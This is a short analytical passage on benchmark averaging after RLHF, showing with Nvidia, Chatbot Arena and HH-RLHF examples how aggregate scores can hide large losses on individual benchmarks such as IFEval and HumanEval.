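After RLHF, the unified Nvidia model's score rose by 20.1 points on ArenaHard and 3.3 on IFBench but fell by 20.7 on IFEval. Nvidia groups all three benchmarks under "alignment". Their average rose only from 54.0 to 54.9, which doesn't show how much the individual scores changed.

Adding benchmarks to an average can make a large loss on one of them harder to see. In an equally weighted average of 11 benchmarks, 2-point gains on ten of them cancel a 20-point loss on the other. An average also leaves out losses in anything that nobody tested. The model trained on the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes ranks second to last of the 14 in the dataset comparison, but without the safety category it would rank fourth, with an average of 52.2, up from the SFT model's 49.8.

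In the HH-RLHF experiment, training on the random subset lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 2.1 points, compared with 5.3 for the full dataset. But the subset did worse on HumanEval, a programming test, where the score fell from 66.5 to 59.2, compared with 62.8 for the full dataset. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between the two trained models is six problems and could be chance, but a team building a coding assistant would want to check it before choosing the subset.
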